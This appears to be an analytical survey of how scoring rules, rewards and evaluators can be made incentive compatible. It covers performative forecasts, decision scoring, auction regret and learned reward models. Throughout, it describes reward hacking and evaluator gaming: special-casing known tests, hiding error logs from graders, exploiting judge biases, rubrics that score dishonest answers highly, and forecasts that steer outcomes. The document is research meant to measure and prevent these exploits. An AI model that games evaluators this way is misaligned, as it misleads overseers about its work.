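Lu, Xu and colleagues prove that if the other reviewer is careful and truthful, nobody can gain more than ε by misreporting. Here ε is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of the other review and the model's predictions. The scheme is therefore approximately incentive compatible in that equilibrium, but ε can be large because the errors add up over a text. If the divergence averages 0.1 per word, a 300-word review gives an ε of 30, while learning the answer to a yes-or-no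 question raises the expected score by at most 0.69. The researchers call their assumption that the model predicts accurately a strong one.

In tests on reviews from a machine learning conference, scores fell when the researchers deleted every other sentence or substituted a review of a different paper. Reviews written by GPT-4 scored below human ones, and those by GPT-3.5 scored lower still. These tests show that the score penalizes uninformative reviews, but none included a reviewer who understood the paper and lied about it.

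In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared several approaches on reviews, summaries and answers to questions. To compute their new score, they split a reference text into claims and use a model to check whether the candidate text supports each one. They then subtract the support for claims from an unrelated reference, so generic praise that fits any paper adds nothing to the score. They tested manipulations, such as adding filler or exaggerating every claim, and degradations, such as deleting sentences.

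| Method | Correlation with human ratings | Manipulations that raised the score, of 30 | Degradations that failed to lower it, of 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four language models as judges | 0.21 to 0.63 | 18 to 26 | 4 to 10 |
| Word probabilities | 0.11 to 0.48 | 7 | 5 |
| Comparison of whole texts | 0.04 to 0.29 | 0 | 15 |
| Comparison claim by claim | 0.20 to 0.47 | 0 | 3 |

The judges agreed most closely with people but were the easiest to manipulate. On all three sets of reviews, all four judges gave higher scores when a program strengthened every claim as far as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 was easy to manipulate as a judge but not when it checked individual claims, so the improvement in the last row comes from the method as well as the model.

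A score can also pass the manipulation tests by being insensitive. The comparison of whole texts resisted every manipulation but missed 15 degradations. The claim-by-claim score missed only three, and omission was again the problem: all three were fluent texts that a model had written from limited information, such as the opening of a news story. Some judges preferred these texts to the originals. In the medical set they may have been right, because Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the replacements and may have included information that the original answers lacked.

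The manipulations were also fixed in advance. Xu, Lu and colleagues prove that if a score is within ε of the true shared information for every possible rewriting, no rewriting that adds no new information can gain more than 2ε on average. They leave training a policy on the score to future work. Such a policy would search for the rewritings where the error is largest.

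## What changes when the report or the action affects the outcome?

The theory of proper scoring rules assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays for the forecast can influence the event. McCarthy stated this assumption openly in 1956, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). The assumption holds for weather forecasts, but many other forecasts do influence the event they predict. Researchers call these forecasts performative. For example, a warning of heavy traffic sends drivers to other roads, and a forecast of inflation can lead people to buy early, which pushes prices up.

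### Forecasts that fulfil themselves

Suppose an AI system publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and customers read it before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the system publishes 50%, enough customers withdraw to make the probability 50%. If it publishes 95%, the resulting panic makes the probability 95%. Both forecasts are self-consistent, meaning that each matches what the system believes once the forecast is out. But the 95% forecast gets a better expected Brier score. A truthful forecast of p has an expected score of −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 at 50% and about −0.05 at 95%. The system therefore scores best by causing the panic, because a nearly certain run is easier to predict. If these are the only two forecasts it can publish, the misreporting gain is zero, but the scoring rule still rewards harming the bank.

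With more forecasts to choose from, the system may also do better by misreporting. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank run whose probability varies smoothly with the forecast and for which 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent. Under the Brier score, the best report is that a run is certain, which makes its probability 94.6% and scores −0.054. Truthful forecasts of 10% and 90% each score −0.09.

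This pattern is typical. Small errors barely reduce accuracy, which is why even a tiny bonus for confidence leads to some exaggeration, and here they can make the outcome easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the function linking forecast to outcome is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report is almost never a self-consistent forecast between 0 and 100%.

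The error depends on how much influence the forecast has. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and each point the forecast moves away from 70% shifts the true probability by 0.2 points in the same direction. Under the Brier score, the best report is 76.7%, which makes the true probability 71.3%. The 5.3-point gap between them equals the influence, 0.2, times the report's distance from 50%. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the gap under the Brier score is never larger than this product.

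If there are only two outcomes and the designer knows a limit on the forecast's influence, some strictly proper score makes the gap as small as the designer likes. But any such score must penalize errors exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might predict badly where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the gap arbitrarily small.

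Training may not find the reports that earn the most. Suppose developers publish forecasts, record what happens, fit the model to those records and repeat. Each round of fitting treats the recorded outcomes as fixed, so it doesn't reward the model for having influenced them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, this process settles on a self-consistent forecast. Which one it reaches depends on where it started, so it could still settle on a forecast that causes a bank run, but not because that forecast scores better. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists ways the incentive to influence outcomes could return. For example, a model might search for the forecast with the highest expected score, or developers might keep whichever models score best after deployment.

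### Removing the reward for predictability

The expected Brier penalty is the squared error of the forecast plus p(1 − p), and only the second part rewards causing a predictable outcome. Boeken and colleagues propose to estimate it and take it out. If n comparable cases receive the same forecast q and the event happens in a share s of them, the forecaster pays

(s − q)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

On average, this penalty equals only the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability, so truthful forecasts of 50% and 95% both have an expected penalty of zero, while exaggerated ones are penalized. The method needs at least two comparable cases, so it can't be used for events that happen only once. It also gives the system no incentive to prefer a calm bank to a panic.

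An audit is another possible remedy. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds a penalty that grows with the distance between the report and the probability the event had before the forecast. In the example with a 70% chance, a penalty equal to the squared distance lowers the best report from 76.7% to 72.5%, and one five times as large lowers it to 70.7%. No penalty brings it to exactly 70%, because the penalty for a tiny exaggeration is smaller than the benefit. Chan proves this for every strictly proper score and every original probability except 0, 50% and 100%.

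Paying a flat fee and relying on the audit alone to penalize misreporting makes the truth the best report. But the auditor then has to know how far the report was from the true probability, which the forecast was supposed to supply. An auditor might find a financial institution's real estimate in its documents, though Chan considers it unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

In Chan's second model, "truthful" is ambiguous because some of a candidate's supporters stay home when a forecast calls that candidate's victory nearly certain. If a candidate would otherwise have a 90% chance of winning, publishing 90% lowers the chance to 64%. Chan counts 90% as the honest report, but a forecaster who publishes it doesn't believe the candidate's chance is 90%. The self-consistent forecast, which is still correct after publication, is about 78%.

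Sometimes no self-consistent forecast exists. In one of Hudson's examples, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. A forecast above 70% triggers the care and is then far too high, while a forecast of 70% or less leaves the risk at 90% and is too low. The best report under the Brier score is exactly 70%, which leaves the patient without extra care.

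### Forecasts for each option

The hospital can instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. If the forecasts affect the patient only through the hospital's decision, neither can change the risk it describes, so the correct forecasts are 20% with extra care and 90% without. But the hospital will see only one of the two results. If the forecaster is truthful, the hospital gives the extra care and the forecaster's expected score is −0.16. If the forecaster claims that extra care would raise the risk to 95%, the hospital withholds it, and the truthful forecast of 90% has an expected score of −0.09. The forecaster gains 0.07 by lying, and the false forecast is never tested because the patient doesn't receive the extra care.

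Othman and Sandholm showed in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) that if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no score can make the truth about every option the only best report, because forecasts for rejected options have no consequences. They also proved that a score that treats all outcomes alike, as the Brier score does, can't guarantee that the forecaster will steer the decision-maker to the best option.

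*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) gives a score that favours success. The forecaster receives 2q − q² if the chosen option succeeds and −q² if it fails, where q is the stated chance of success for that option. This is the Brier score plus one point for success, which Damani and colleagues later used to train models to state their confidence. If the true chance of success is p, a truthful forecaster expects a score of p², so it does best when the decision-maker takes the option most likely to succeed. If the patient's survival counts as success, the forecaster expects 0.64 with extra care, where the chance of survival is 0.8, and 0.01 without it, where the chance is 0.1.

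The incentive to report honestly fails again if several forecasters revise a shared forecast and each earns the improvement in its score. In a case Chen and Kash discuss, the shared forecast gives two options an 80% and a 30% chance of success. The last forecaster agrees about the first option but believes the second has a 75% chance. If the forecaster reports 75%, the decision-maker takes the first option, and the forecaster earns nothing because the forecast for that option didn't change. If the forecaster claims 81% instead, the decision-maker takes the second option, and the forecaster earns about 0.20 for the revision.

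### Choosing at random

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, restore the incentive to tell the truth about every option. The decision-maker chooses at random, giving each option some chance, and divides the forecaster's score by the chance of the option taken. An option with chance d then contributes

d × (score/d) = score

to the expected total. The chances cancel out, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing them, and a strictly proper score applies to every forecast. Claiming that extra care carries a 95% risk instead of 20% now costs 0.75², or 0.56, on average.

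The drawback is that the hospital must sometimes withhold care that it believes would save the patient. Chen and colleagues prove that a market of forecasters needs every option to have a positive chance of being chosen, and a single forecaster nearly always does too. The chance can be tiny, but a 1% chance means multiplying the option's score by 100, so payments become erratic. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a terrible option because a random number generator picked it, and that training on very rare choices would need enormous amounts of data.

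### Paying the adviser in shares

A decision-maker who will always take the best-looking option can ask an expert for less information. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules*, the expert recommends an option and forecasts its result, and the decision-maker follows the recommendation. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a scoring rule that encourages good recommendations can strictly reward truthful reporting of only one thing about the result, its expected value to the decision-maker. Rewarding accuracy about anything else would make the expert favour options with predictable results.

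Every scheme that works amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the result. Under Othman and Sandholm's score, stating a confidence of q is like buying 2q shares that each pay 1 on success. The price per share rises steadily from 0 to q, so the total cost is q². An expert who believes success is 80% likely keeps buying until the price reaches 0.80, and so reveals that belief. Owning the shares then gives the expert a reason to recommend the option most likely to succeed.

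The expected value determines the whole forecast when there are only two possible results, but with three, forecasts with different risks can have the same expected value. Suppose a working installation is worth 1, a harmless failure 0 and a wiped disk −4. An expert believes a plan has an 80% chance of working and a 5% chance of wiping the disk, so its expected value is 0.6. A plan with a 64% chance of working and a 1% chance of wiping the disk has the same expected value. The expert therefore loses nothing by describing the first plan as if it were the second.

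Boeken and colleagues can recover the full forecast for the chosen option in a special case. If the decision-maker knows that the best option always beats the others by more than 0.1, a strictly proper score worth at most 0.1 can reward accuracy without making a worse option more profitable. A designer with two experts could also pay one in shares for recommending an option and the other by a strictly proper score for forecasting that option's result. All these schemes require someone to value the result afterwards.

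### Competing forecasters

Hudson's scheme avoids this by having two forecasters compete. Both give forecasts for every option, and each earns its own strictly proper score minus the other's. The hospital uses the more favourable forecast for each option, then takes the option with the best forecast. Withholding care would make the result easier for both forecasters to predict, so it would not change the difference between their scores.

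A forecaster doesn't gain by lying about the options either. If one forecaster claims a 95% risk with extra care and the other truthfully says 20%, the hospital believes the 20% forecast and gives the care, and the liar loses 0.56. If the liar instead claims that withholding care would lower the risk to 10%, the hospital withholds it and the liar loses 0.64. Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the option it would prefer if it knew the truth, and the forecasts for that option are truthful. He also proves that, among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scores of this kind can achieve that result.

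The proof assumes that both forecasters know the same true probabilities. If one knows that an option has a 75% chance of success and the other thinks it has 30%, the better-informed forecaster gains whenever the decision-maker takes that option. It can then benefit from claiming 81% to beat a rival option at 80%, just as in the shared forecast. Two copies of one model would have the same information, but they would score zero on any report they both gave, so telling the same lie would not change their scores.

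Hudson tested the scheme in a small simulated world with eight options and eight outcomes. He trained neural networks to forecast the outcomes, deliberately including each forecast's effect on the decision in the training signal. Without competition, the models became more accurate about the chosen options because they steered the choice towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all options rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both accuracy and results kept improving. Competition also removed much of the manipulation that models had already learned. The experiment shows that training can produce manipulative forecasts when the signal rewards them directly, a reward that is absent when a model is fitted to past records.

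### Paying for work by its measured features

A coding agent often makes a repair itself instead of advising on one. It then has no forecast to misstate, but it can direct its effort at whatever the evaluator measures. Suppose the agent can read some of a program's tests, and the evaluator later runs new ones. The table shows how many additional tests pass for each hour of work, and what the agent earns for that hour under two rewards.

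| Activity | Known tests | New tests | Reward: one point per known test | Reward: one point per test of either kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the program | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Adding special cases for the known tests | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If passing a known test earns a points and passing a new test earns b points, an hour of repair earns 2a + 2b and an hour of special cases earns 3a. Repair earns more when b is greater than half of a. The evaluator can therefore favor repair by giving enough weight to a feature that special cases don't improve, here performance on new tests, without having to detect the special cases.

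Suppose a reviewer's rating of the agent's summary replaces the new tests. If an hour of repair still adds 2 to each measure, but an hour spent on special cases and a polished summary adds 3, gaming earns a higher reward than repair under any positive weights. A negative weight would reward the agent for failing tests or writing bad summaries.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) is about which kinds of effort an evaluator can induce by choosing how to score. When features add up in proportion to effort, as here, some set of non-negative weights makes an activity at least tied for best if and only if no other use of the same effort scores higher on every measured feature. If another use scores higher on all of them, it earns more under any such weights. If none does, we can plot every possible use of an hour as a point on a graph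 of the two features and draw a line through the desired activity with no points beyond it. The slope of that line gives the weights.

Two tricks combined can beat repair on both features even when neither does so alone. Suppose an hour of writing special cases adds 5 to the known tests and nothing to the rating, an hour of polishing adds 5 to the rating and nothing to the tests, and an hour of repair adds 2 to each. Half an hour of each trick then adds 2.5 to both. Whatever weights the evaluator puts on the two features, at least one of the tricks earns a higher reward than repair, so the evaluator needs a different measurement.

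Kleinberg and Raghavan's agents always try to raise their score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead studies agents that want to pass a test with reasonably high probability and may not fully know how it works. A pass mark can make gaming worthwhile again. If the agent in the table must pass six known tests and two new ones, three hours of repair would be enough, but one hour of repair and 80 minutes of special cases is quicker. If it had to pass six new tests instead of two, repair would be the only way to succeed.

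Some valuable work may not affect any measured feature. The model in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. Paying for the measured part of a job draws effort away from the rest. If the evaluator has only the known tests, a programmer paid for passing them will just write special cases for those tests, while one on a salary might repair the program out of professional pride. This applies only partly to training, because a model learns nothing from a reward that never varies. A developer can leave the known tests out of the reward, but the model then has to learn to repair the program some other way.

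### What a truthful action could be

Oesterheld and Conitzer call a recommendation truthful if it is best given the decision-maker's preferences and the expert's own beliefs. We can call an action truthful if the agent would have to recommend it under that definition. The counterpart of the misreporting gain is then how much more the agent can earn than the best policy that takes only truthful actions. For six hours' work scored only on known tests, the agent can earn 18 points and the best truthful policy earns 12, so the gain is 6 points.

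The analogy is limited, because whether a report is truthful depends only on the agent's beliefs, while whether an action is truthful also depends on what the decision-maker wants and what the agent can do. An agent can also report truthfully on an untruthful action, by adding special cases to the program and openly saying so, or act truthfully but report untruthfully, by repairing the program properly but hiding a remaining bug.

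The revelation principle also has to change when agents take actions as well as report, because a mediator can send messages for an agent but can't do the agent's work. The scheme must therefore make it worthwhile for the agent both to report truthfully and to do the work the mediator then assigns.

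## How can the largest gain from misreporting be measured?

A reward fails an exact test of incentive compatibility if even one lie is profitable, and almost every practical reward fails. Most auctions also fail. *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2019) reports that the US Treasury has long sold bills in auctions where winners pay what they bid, which gives bidders a reason to bid less than the bills are worth to them. These rules remain in use partly because they are easy to explain. A more practical standard is approximate incentive compatibility, which allows a gain from lying of at most epsilon, but that gain depends on which situations we average over.

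### Worst-case and average gains

Suppose the highest bidder wins an object and pays their own bid. A bidder's value for the object and the only rival's bid are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Bidding the true value earns nothing, because a winner pays exactly what the object is worth to them. A bidder with value v who bids b wins with probability b and makes a profit of v − b if they win, so the expected profit is b(v − b). The best bid is v/2, which earns an expected profit of v²/4.

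| Bidder's value | Rival's bid | Largest gain from a false bid |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Worst case | Almost 1 |
| Worst case | Average, unknown to the bidder | 0.25 |
| Average | Average, unknown to the bidder | 0.083 |
| Average | Average, known to the bidder | 0.167 |

The gain of almost 1 requires a bidder with a value of 1 and a rival who bids nearly zero. Balcan and colleagues don't try to estimate this kind of gain, because it doesn't depend on how likely each situation is and a sample can miss the situation that produces it. Their main measure averages the gain over everyone else's values and then takes the worst case over the bidder's own value, which gives 0.25 here.

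The misreporting gain is an average over all the situations a policy encounters, so it corresponds to the 0.083 in the auction. Knowing the rival's bid doubles the bidder's average gain, and the additional 0.083 corresponds to the evaluator-modelling gain.

A policy with an average gain of 0.01 per question might gain a little on every question or a full point on one question in a hundred. If those rare questions are about whether software is safe to release, the average can hide a serious problem, so the developer needs to know the gain on them separately.

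### Estimating the gain from a sample

Balcan and colleagues assume that the designer has a sample of bidders but doesn't know the full distribution they come from. Their method lists possible true values and false bids on an evenly spaced grid, calculates the gain from each combination averaged over the sample, and takes the largest average.

A coarse grid can miss a profitable lie because profit jumps when a bid exceeds a rival's. In one of their examples, the bidder's value is 1 and the grid is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the sampled rival bids are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the best bid on the grid gains 0.25, close to the true maximum of 0.30. If the rival bids all lie between 0.775 and 0.85, no bid on the grid gains anything, but a bid just above 0.85 gains 0.15. Rewards with an approval threshold have the same kind of jump.

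Balcan and colleagues prove that, for several common auctions, a fine enough grid avoids this problem if bidders' values are not too concentrated. The error is then roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the sample about halves the error. Adding the error to the estimate gives an upper limit on the true gain that holds with high probability.

This upper limit depends on covering all possible lies with a grid, which is easy when a bid is a single number. But ten items with 1,000 possible bids each give 10³⁰ combinations, and free text allows far more.

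### What a weak search misses

Where a grid is impossible, researchers search for profitable misreports instead. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) trained a neural network called RegretNet to run auctions. Its input is the bids, and its output is who gets each item and what they pay. Training increases revenue while reducing regret, which is the most a bidder could have gained by changing their bid, given everyone else's bids. To find the regret, a program starts from false bids and adjusts them step by step to increase the bidder's profit.

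Dütting and colleagues prove that if average regret is low on a large enough sample of bidders, it will also be low on new bidders. But regret in the theorem is the gain from the best possible lie, which the program may not find.

*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurements for several auction networks with a stronger search. The search first found the best lie about each item separately, then used these lies as starting points for lies about all the items together. The table shows average regret with three bidders and ten items, each worth between 0 and 1 to a bidder.

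| Network | Regret with the original search | Regret with the stronger search |
|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| ALGnet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 |

RegretNet's original search used 1,000 starting points for each bidder, and its result held up, but the original search for RegretFormer used only one. With two bidders and two items, a version of RegretFormer trained to a stricter limit had reported regret of 0.00004 but actual regret of at least 0.018. For ALGnet, lying about a single item gained 0.0022, more than the original search had found for lies of any kind. Trying simple lies first therefore takes little computation and can show that a complicated search has missed larger gains.

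A proof can cover lies that a search did not try. Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, adapted methods for verifying neural networks to check whether bidders with particular values could gain by lying. Each proof covers only the values it was calculated for.

### Raters who misstate their preferences

A reward learned from human preferences can also give the raters a reason to lie. Suppose one rater cares only about a program's speed and another only about its readability. Program A scores 0.5 on both, and program B scores 0.75 on speed and 0 on readability. The developer adds up the raters' reported preferences and chooses A if both are honest. If the first rater also pretends to dislike readability as much as the second rater likes it, their opinions on readability cancel out and the developer chooses B. The first rater gains 0.25, while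 the average satisfaction of the two raters falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

This example comes from Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They prove that with k raters, any method under which no rater can ever gain by lying achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof treats training as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

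Allowing raters a small gain from misreporting makes a better policy possible. Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate how much each rater values each feature of an answer, then use the median for each feature. If three raters give readability weights of 0, 0.6 and 1, the first can't lower the median by claiming −1, although this would lower the average from 0.53 to 0.20. Because the estimates are uncertain, they choose the policy that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data.

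A rater's gain from lying is then at most a constant times

κ × √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where n is the number of comparisons per rater, d is the number of features, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The factor κ is small when a rater's comparisons are informative about every policy that training could produce, including policies that only a lie would lead to. Apart from κ, four times as many comparisons halve the bound.

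Using the median still lowers quality because, even with unlimited comparisons, it can differ from the average preference that the developer wants to satisfy. This part of the loss shrinks only as more raters take part. The result also assumes that the developer can adjust each feature independently within fixed limits, which isn't true of a choice between programs A and B.

Payments can avoid this loss. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) study people who compare ways of sharing a resource, such as flexible electricity use. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism pays each person according to how their answers affect everyone else's costs, so minimizing the total cost is also in that person's interest. Estimation errors mean that lying can still be profitable, but the possible gain shrinks in inverse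 proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. With truthful answers, the total cost approaches its minimum at the same rate.

These bounds limit what raters can gain by lying, but a policy can still gain by bluffing sincere raters.

### Why a small average error is not enough

A low average error on ordinary answers, which developers often measure to test a reward model, doesn't limit the misreporting gain. Suppose a reward model scores every truthful answer correctly, and the best earns 0.8. One answer in 10,000 from the starting policy contains a particular false claim. Such an answer is worth 0, but the reward model gives it 1. The mean squared error is 0.0001, yet the misreporting gain is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the false claim were a thousand times rarer, the error would be a thousand times smaller, but the gain would still be 0.2.

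The false claim becomes common when a developer generates many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. The developer keeps the false claim about 1% of the time with 100 answers, 10% with 1,000 and 63% with 10,000. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which optimization concentrates on answers whose scores are much too high, including answers that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data.

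Many other errors are harmless. If a reward model gives a poor answer 0.3 instead of 0.1, the average error rises, but the best answer still scores highest. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) identifies the more dangerous case, in which a poor answer scores higher than the best one.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the loss in quality from choosing the best-scoring of N answers can grow roughly as

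√(N × mean squared error).

They also found that accuracy on school mathematics problems first rose and then fell as the number of answers grew, while the reward kept rising.

Their analysis also leads to an upper limit on the misreporting gain for policies that stay close to the starting policy. Take an answer from the new policy and calculate how many times more likely it is under that policy than under the starting one. The average of this ratio over the new policy's answers is called the coverage coefficient, C. The reward model's average error on the new policy is at most √(C × mean squared error). If lying never improves true quality, the most that lying can gain is this error on the lying policy plus the same error on the best truthful one:

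misreporting gain ≤ 2√(C × mean squared error),

provided C is the larger of the two policies' coefficients. With a mean squared error of 0.0001, the limit is 0.04 when C is 4 and 0.2 when C is 100. A policy that always makes the false claim has a C of 10,000, which gives a limit of 2, too high to be useful on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Auditing a learned reward

For policies that can move further from the starting point, a developer has to look for profitable lies directly. The auction methods suggest the following procedure:

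1. Choose questions whose answers are known and on which the model's belief is clear, for example because it gives the same answer every time when nothing depends on it.
2. Write truthful answers that match the false ones in length and style.
3. Search for false answers with a higher reward by sampling many answers, rewriting promising ones or training a model on the reward.
4. Apply the successful tricks to new questions and score the results afresh.
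5. Report the average gap between the best false and best truthful answers, its uncertainty, and the types of question with the largest gaps.

Matching answers for length matters because a false answer may win only by being longer. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of the five judge models preferred padded answers, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44. Claude leaned towards shorter answers, at −0.12, and GPT-4o was almost neutral, so an auditor can't use the same length correction for every judge. When measuring other biases, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) controls for length by excluding pairs in which the worse answer is more than twice as long as the better one.

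A search for the highest-scoring answer tends to pick one whose score is too high by chance. If 100 equally good answers are scored with random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score will be about 0.13 too high on average. Scoring that answer again on new questions removes this bias.

The auditor can measure the evaluator-modelling gain by running the search twice, once with information about the evaluator and once without. Both searches should include truthful answers, because a policy can use information about the evaluator without lying.

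A search gives only a lower bound on the highest reward from lying, since it may miss a better lie. If it finds no profitable lie on 300 questions, it could still succeed on about 1% of all questions, and a stronger search might succeed more often. The auditor can also overestimate the gain from lying by comparing a lie with a badly written truthful answer. An auction has only one truthful bid, but a truthful answer can take many forms, so the auditor should search just as hard for truthful answers that score well. The difference between the best rewards found for lying and for telling the truth is a guaranteed lower bound on the gain from misreporting only if the auditor knows the most that a truthful answer can earn.

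### An attack on generated rubrics

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a similar audit of rubrics, the lists of criteria that judges use to score answers. Language models now write many of these rubrics. Each test question asked for a conclusion that the small set of documents supplied with it could not support, so an honest answer had to point this out. One model wrote a rubric for the question. Claude Opus 5 then read the rubric and wrote an answer designed to score as high as possible, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored this answer and a fixed honest one. Opus 5 then checked its own answer against a prepared list of permitted and forbidden claims.

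One question required an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The documents contained no trials of prevention, but the rubric gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, as if a lack of trials showed that the drug doesn't work. That answer scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

Qin and colleagues tested rubrics from eleven models on 150 questions. A dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one on 8% of questions for the best model and 26% for the worst. On 45 questions chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the failure rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the prepared lists of claims had no failures on these 45 questions, so failure on them was avoidable. Asking the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rate for all three models tested, but the best of the three still failed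 on 22% of the 45 questions.

These rates measure how often lying scored at least as well as honesty, not how much it gained. They also depend heavily on which model judges what counts as dishonest. Qin and colleagues kept one set of 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only the model that checked for forbidden claims. The failure rate was 33% with Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. One rubric per question is also a small sample. When Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard questions, some rubrics passed and others failed for the same question in 27 cases.

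A specialized detector might help with checking. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) compared 500 genuine answers with 500 that exploited a reward model's flaws, all chosen for their high scores. A detector that used the reward model's internal activity estimated the probability that each answer was genuine. Its estimates averaged 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the others. GPT-4, which saw only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34.

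*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that reports of such exploits state how many independent runs the researchers did, whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, how they decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole. Developers should also repeat the whole audit after a repair. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several related superficial features, so correcting a bias towards one can shift optimization to another.

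### A check that needs no data

A causal influence diagram is sometimes enough to rule out an incentive. It uses arrows to show what affects what, and marks the agent's decisions and rewards. Tom Everitt and others published rules in 2021 for reading incentives from such diagrams.

An agent can benefit from influencing an evaluator's belief only if a chain of arrows leads from its action to the belief and then to the reward. In the CUDA example, the agent's command affects the log, the log affects the grader's belief, and the belief determines the grade. If a test program sets the reward instead, no arrow leads from the grader's belief to the reward, so misleading the grader does not increase the reward.

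Similarly, the agent can use a grader's identity only if an arrow leads from that identity, or from something that reveals it, to the agent's decision. Assigning graders at random after the agent has answered removes this arrow.

A chain of arrows in a causal diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, not how large the gain is. It also doesn't distinguish deception from honest influence, since an agent that leaves its errors in the log influences the grader's belief too. Francis Rhys Ward and others therefore added conditions about intention and belief when they used causal diagrams to define deception in 2023. The diagram must also include every relevant arrow. If it omits the agent's ability to edit the test program, it will wrongly rule out the incentive to cheat.

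### Four flaws on one scale

To compare different flaws, suppose an agent believes that a program has a 70% chance of working and reports a probability to a grader, who applies the Brier score. With no flaws, the truth earns −0.21 on average. We can then add four flaws separately:

- **Random label flips:** the grader's record is wrong 10% of the time, purely by chance.
- **Length bonus:** a long report earns an extra 0.1. In the mixed case, half the graders add 0.1 and the other half deduct it.
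- **Unseen log:** the grader sees only a log, and the agent can suppress its error messages so that every program appears to work. In the mixed case, half the graders run the program themselves. Suppressing errors counts as misreporting.
- **Confident tone:** the grader adds 0.1 times the stated probability. In the mixed case, half the graders add 0.2 times the probability and the other half add nothing.

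| Flaw | Graders | Best policy | Best truthful policy | Best policy without facts about graders | Misreporting gain | Evaluator-modelling gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label flips | Alike | −0.2244 | −0.2260 | −0.2244 | 0.0016 | 0 |
| Length bonus | Alike | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Length bonus | Mixed | −0.16 | −0.16 | −0.21 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Unseen log | Alike | 0 | −0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
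| Unseen log | Mixed | −0.105 | −0.21 | −0.1275 | 0.105 | 0.0225 |
| Confident tone | Alike | −0.1375 | −0.14 | −0.1375 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Confident tone | Mixed | −0.135 | −0.14 | −0.1375 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |

Running the program for half the graders cuts the misreporting gain from the unseen log in half, but it also rewards recognizing who is grading. Of the flaws in the table, mixed preferences about length create the largest gain from modelling the evaluator.

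The size of the gain also determines how many questions an audit needs. If all graders rely on the log, hiding errors raises the score on every question, by 0.09 when the program works and 0.49 when it doesn't, so a few questions would reveal the problem. If all graders like a confident tone, reporting 75% instead of 70% gives the largest average gain. It raises the score by about 0.03 when the program works and lowers it by about 0.07 when it doesn't. The average gain is only 0.0025, which is small compared with this variation, so an audit would need about 1,350 questions for the expected gain to be two standard errors above zero.

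## What must the designer know about the agent?

To calculate a misreporting gain, we have to say what the agent believes and what it wants. When we compared four flaws, for example, the agent believed that a program had a 70% chance of working and wanted only the highest score. A designer facing a real agent has to assume such things, and some schemes assume more than others:

| Scheme | What it assumes about beliefs | What it assumes about private aims |
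|---|---|---|
| Proper score with a checked outcome | Nothing | The agent wants only the score |
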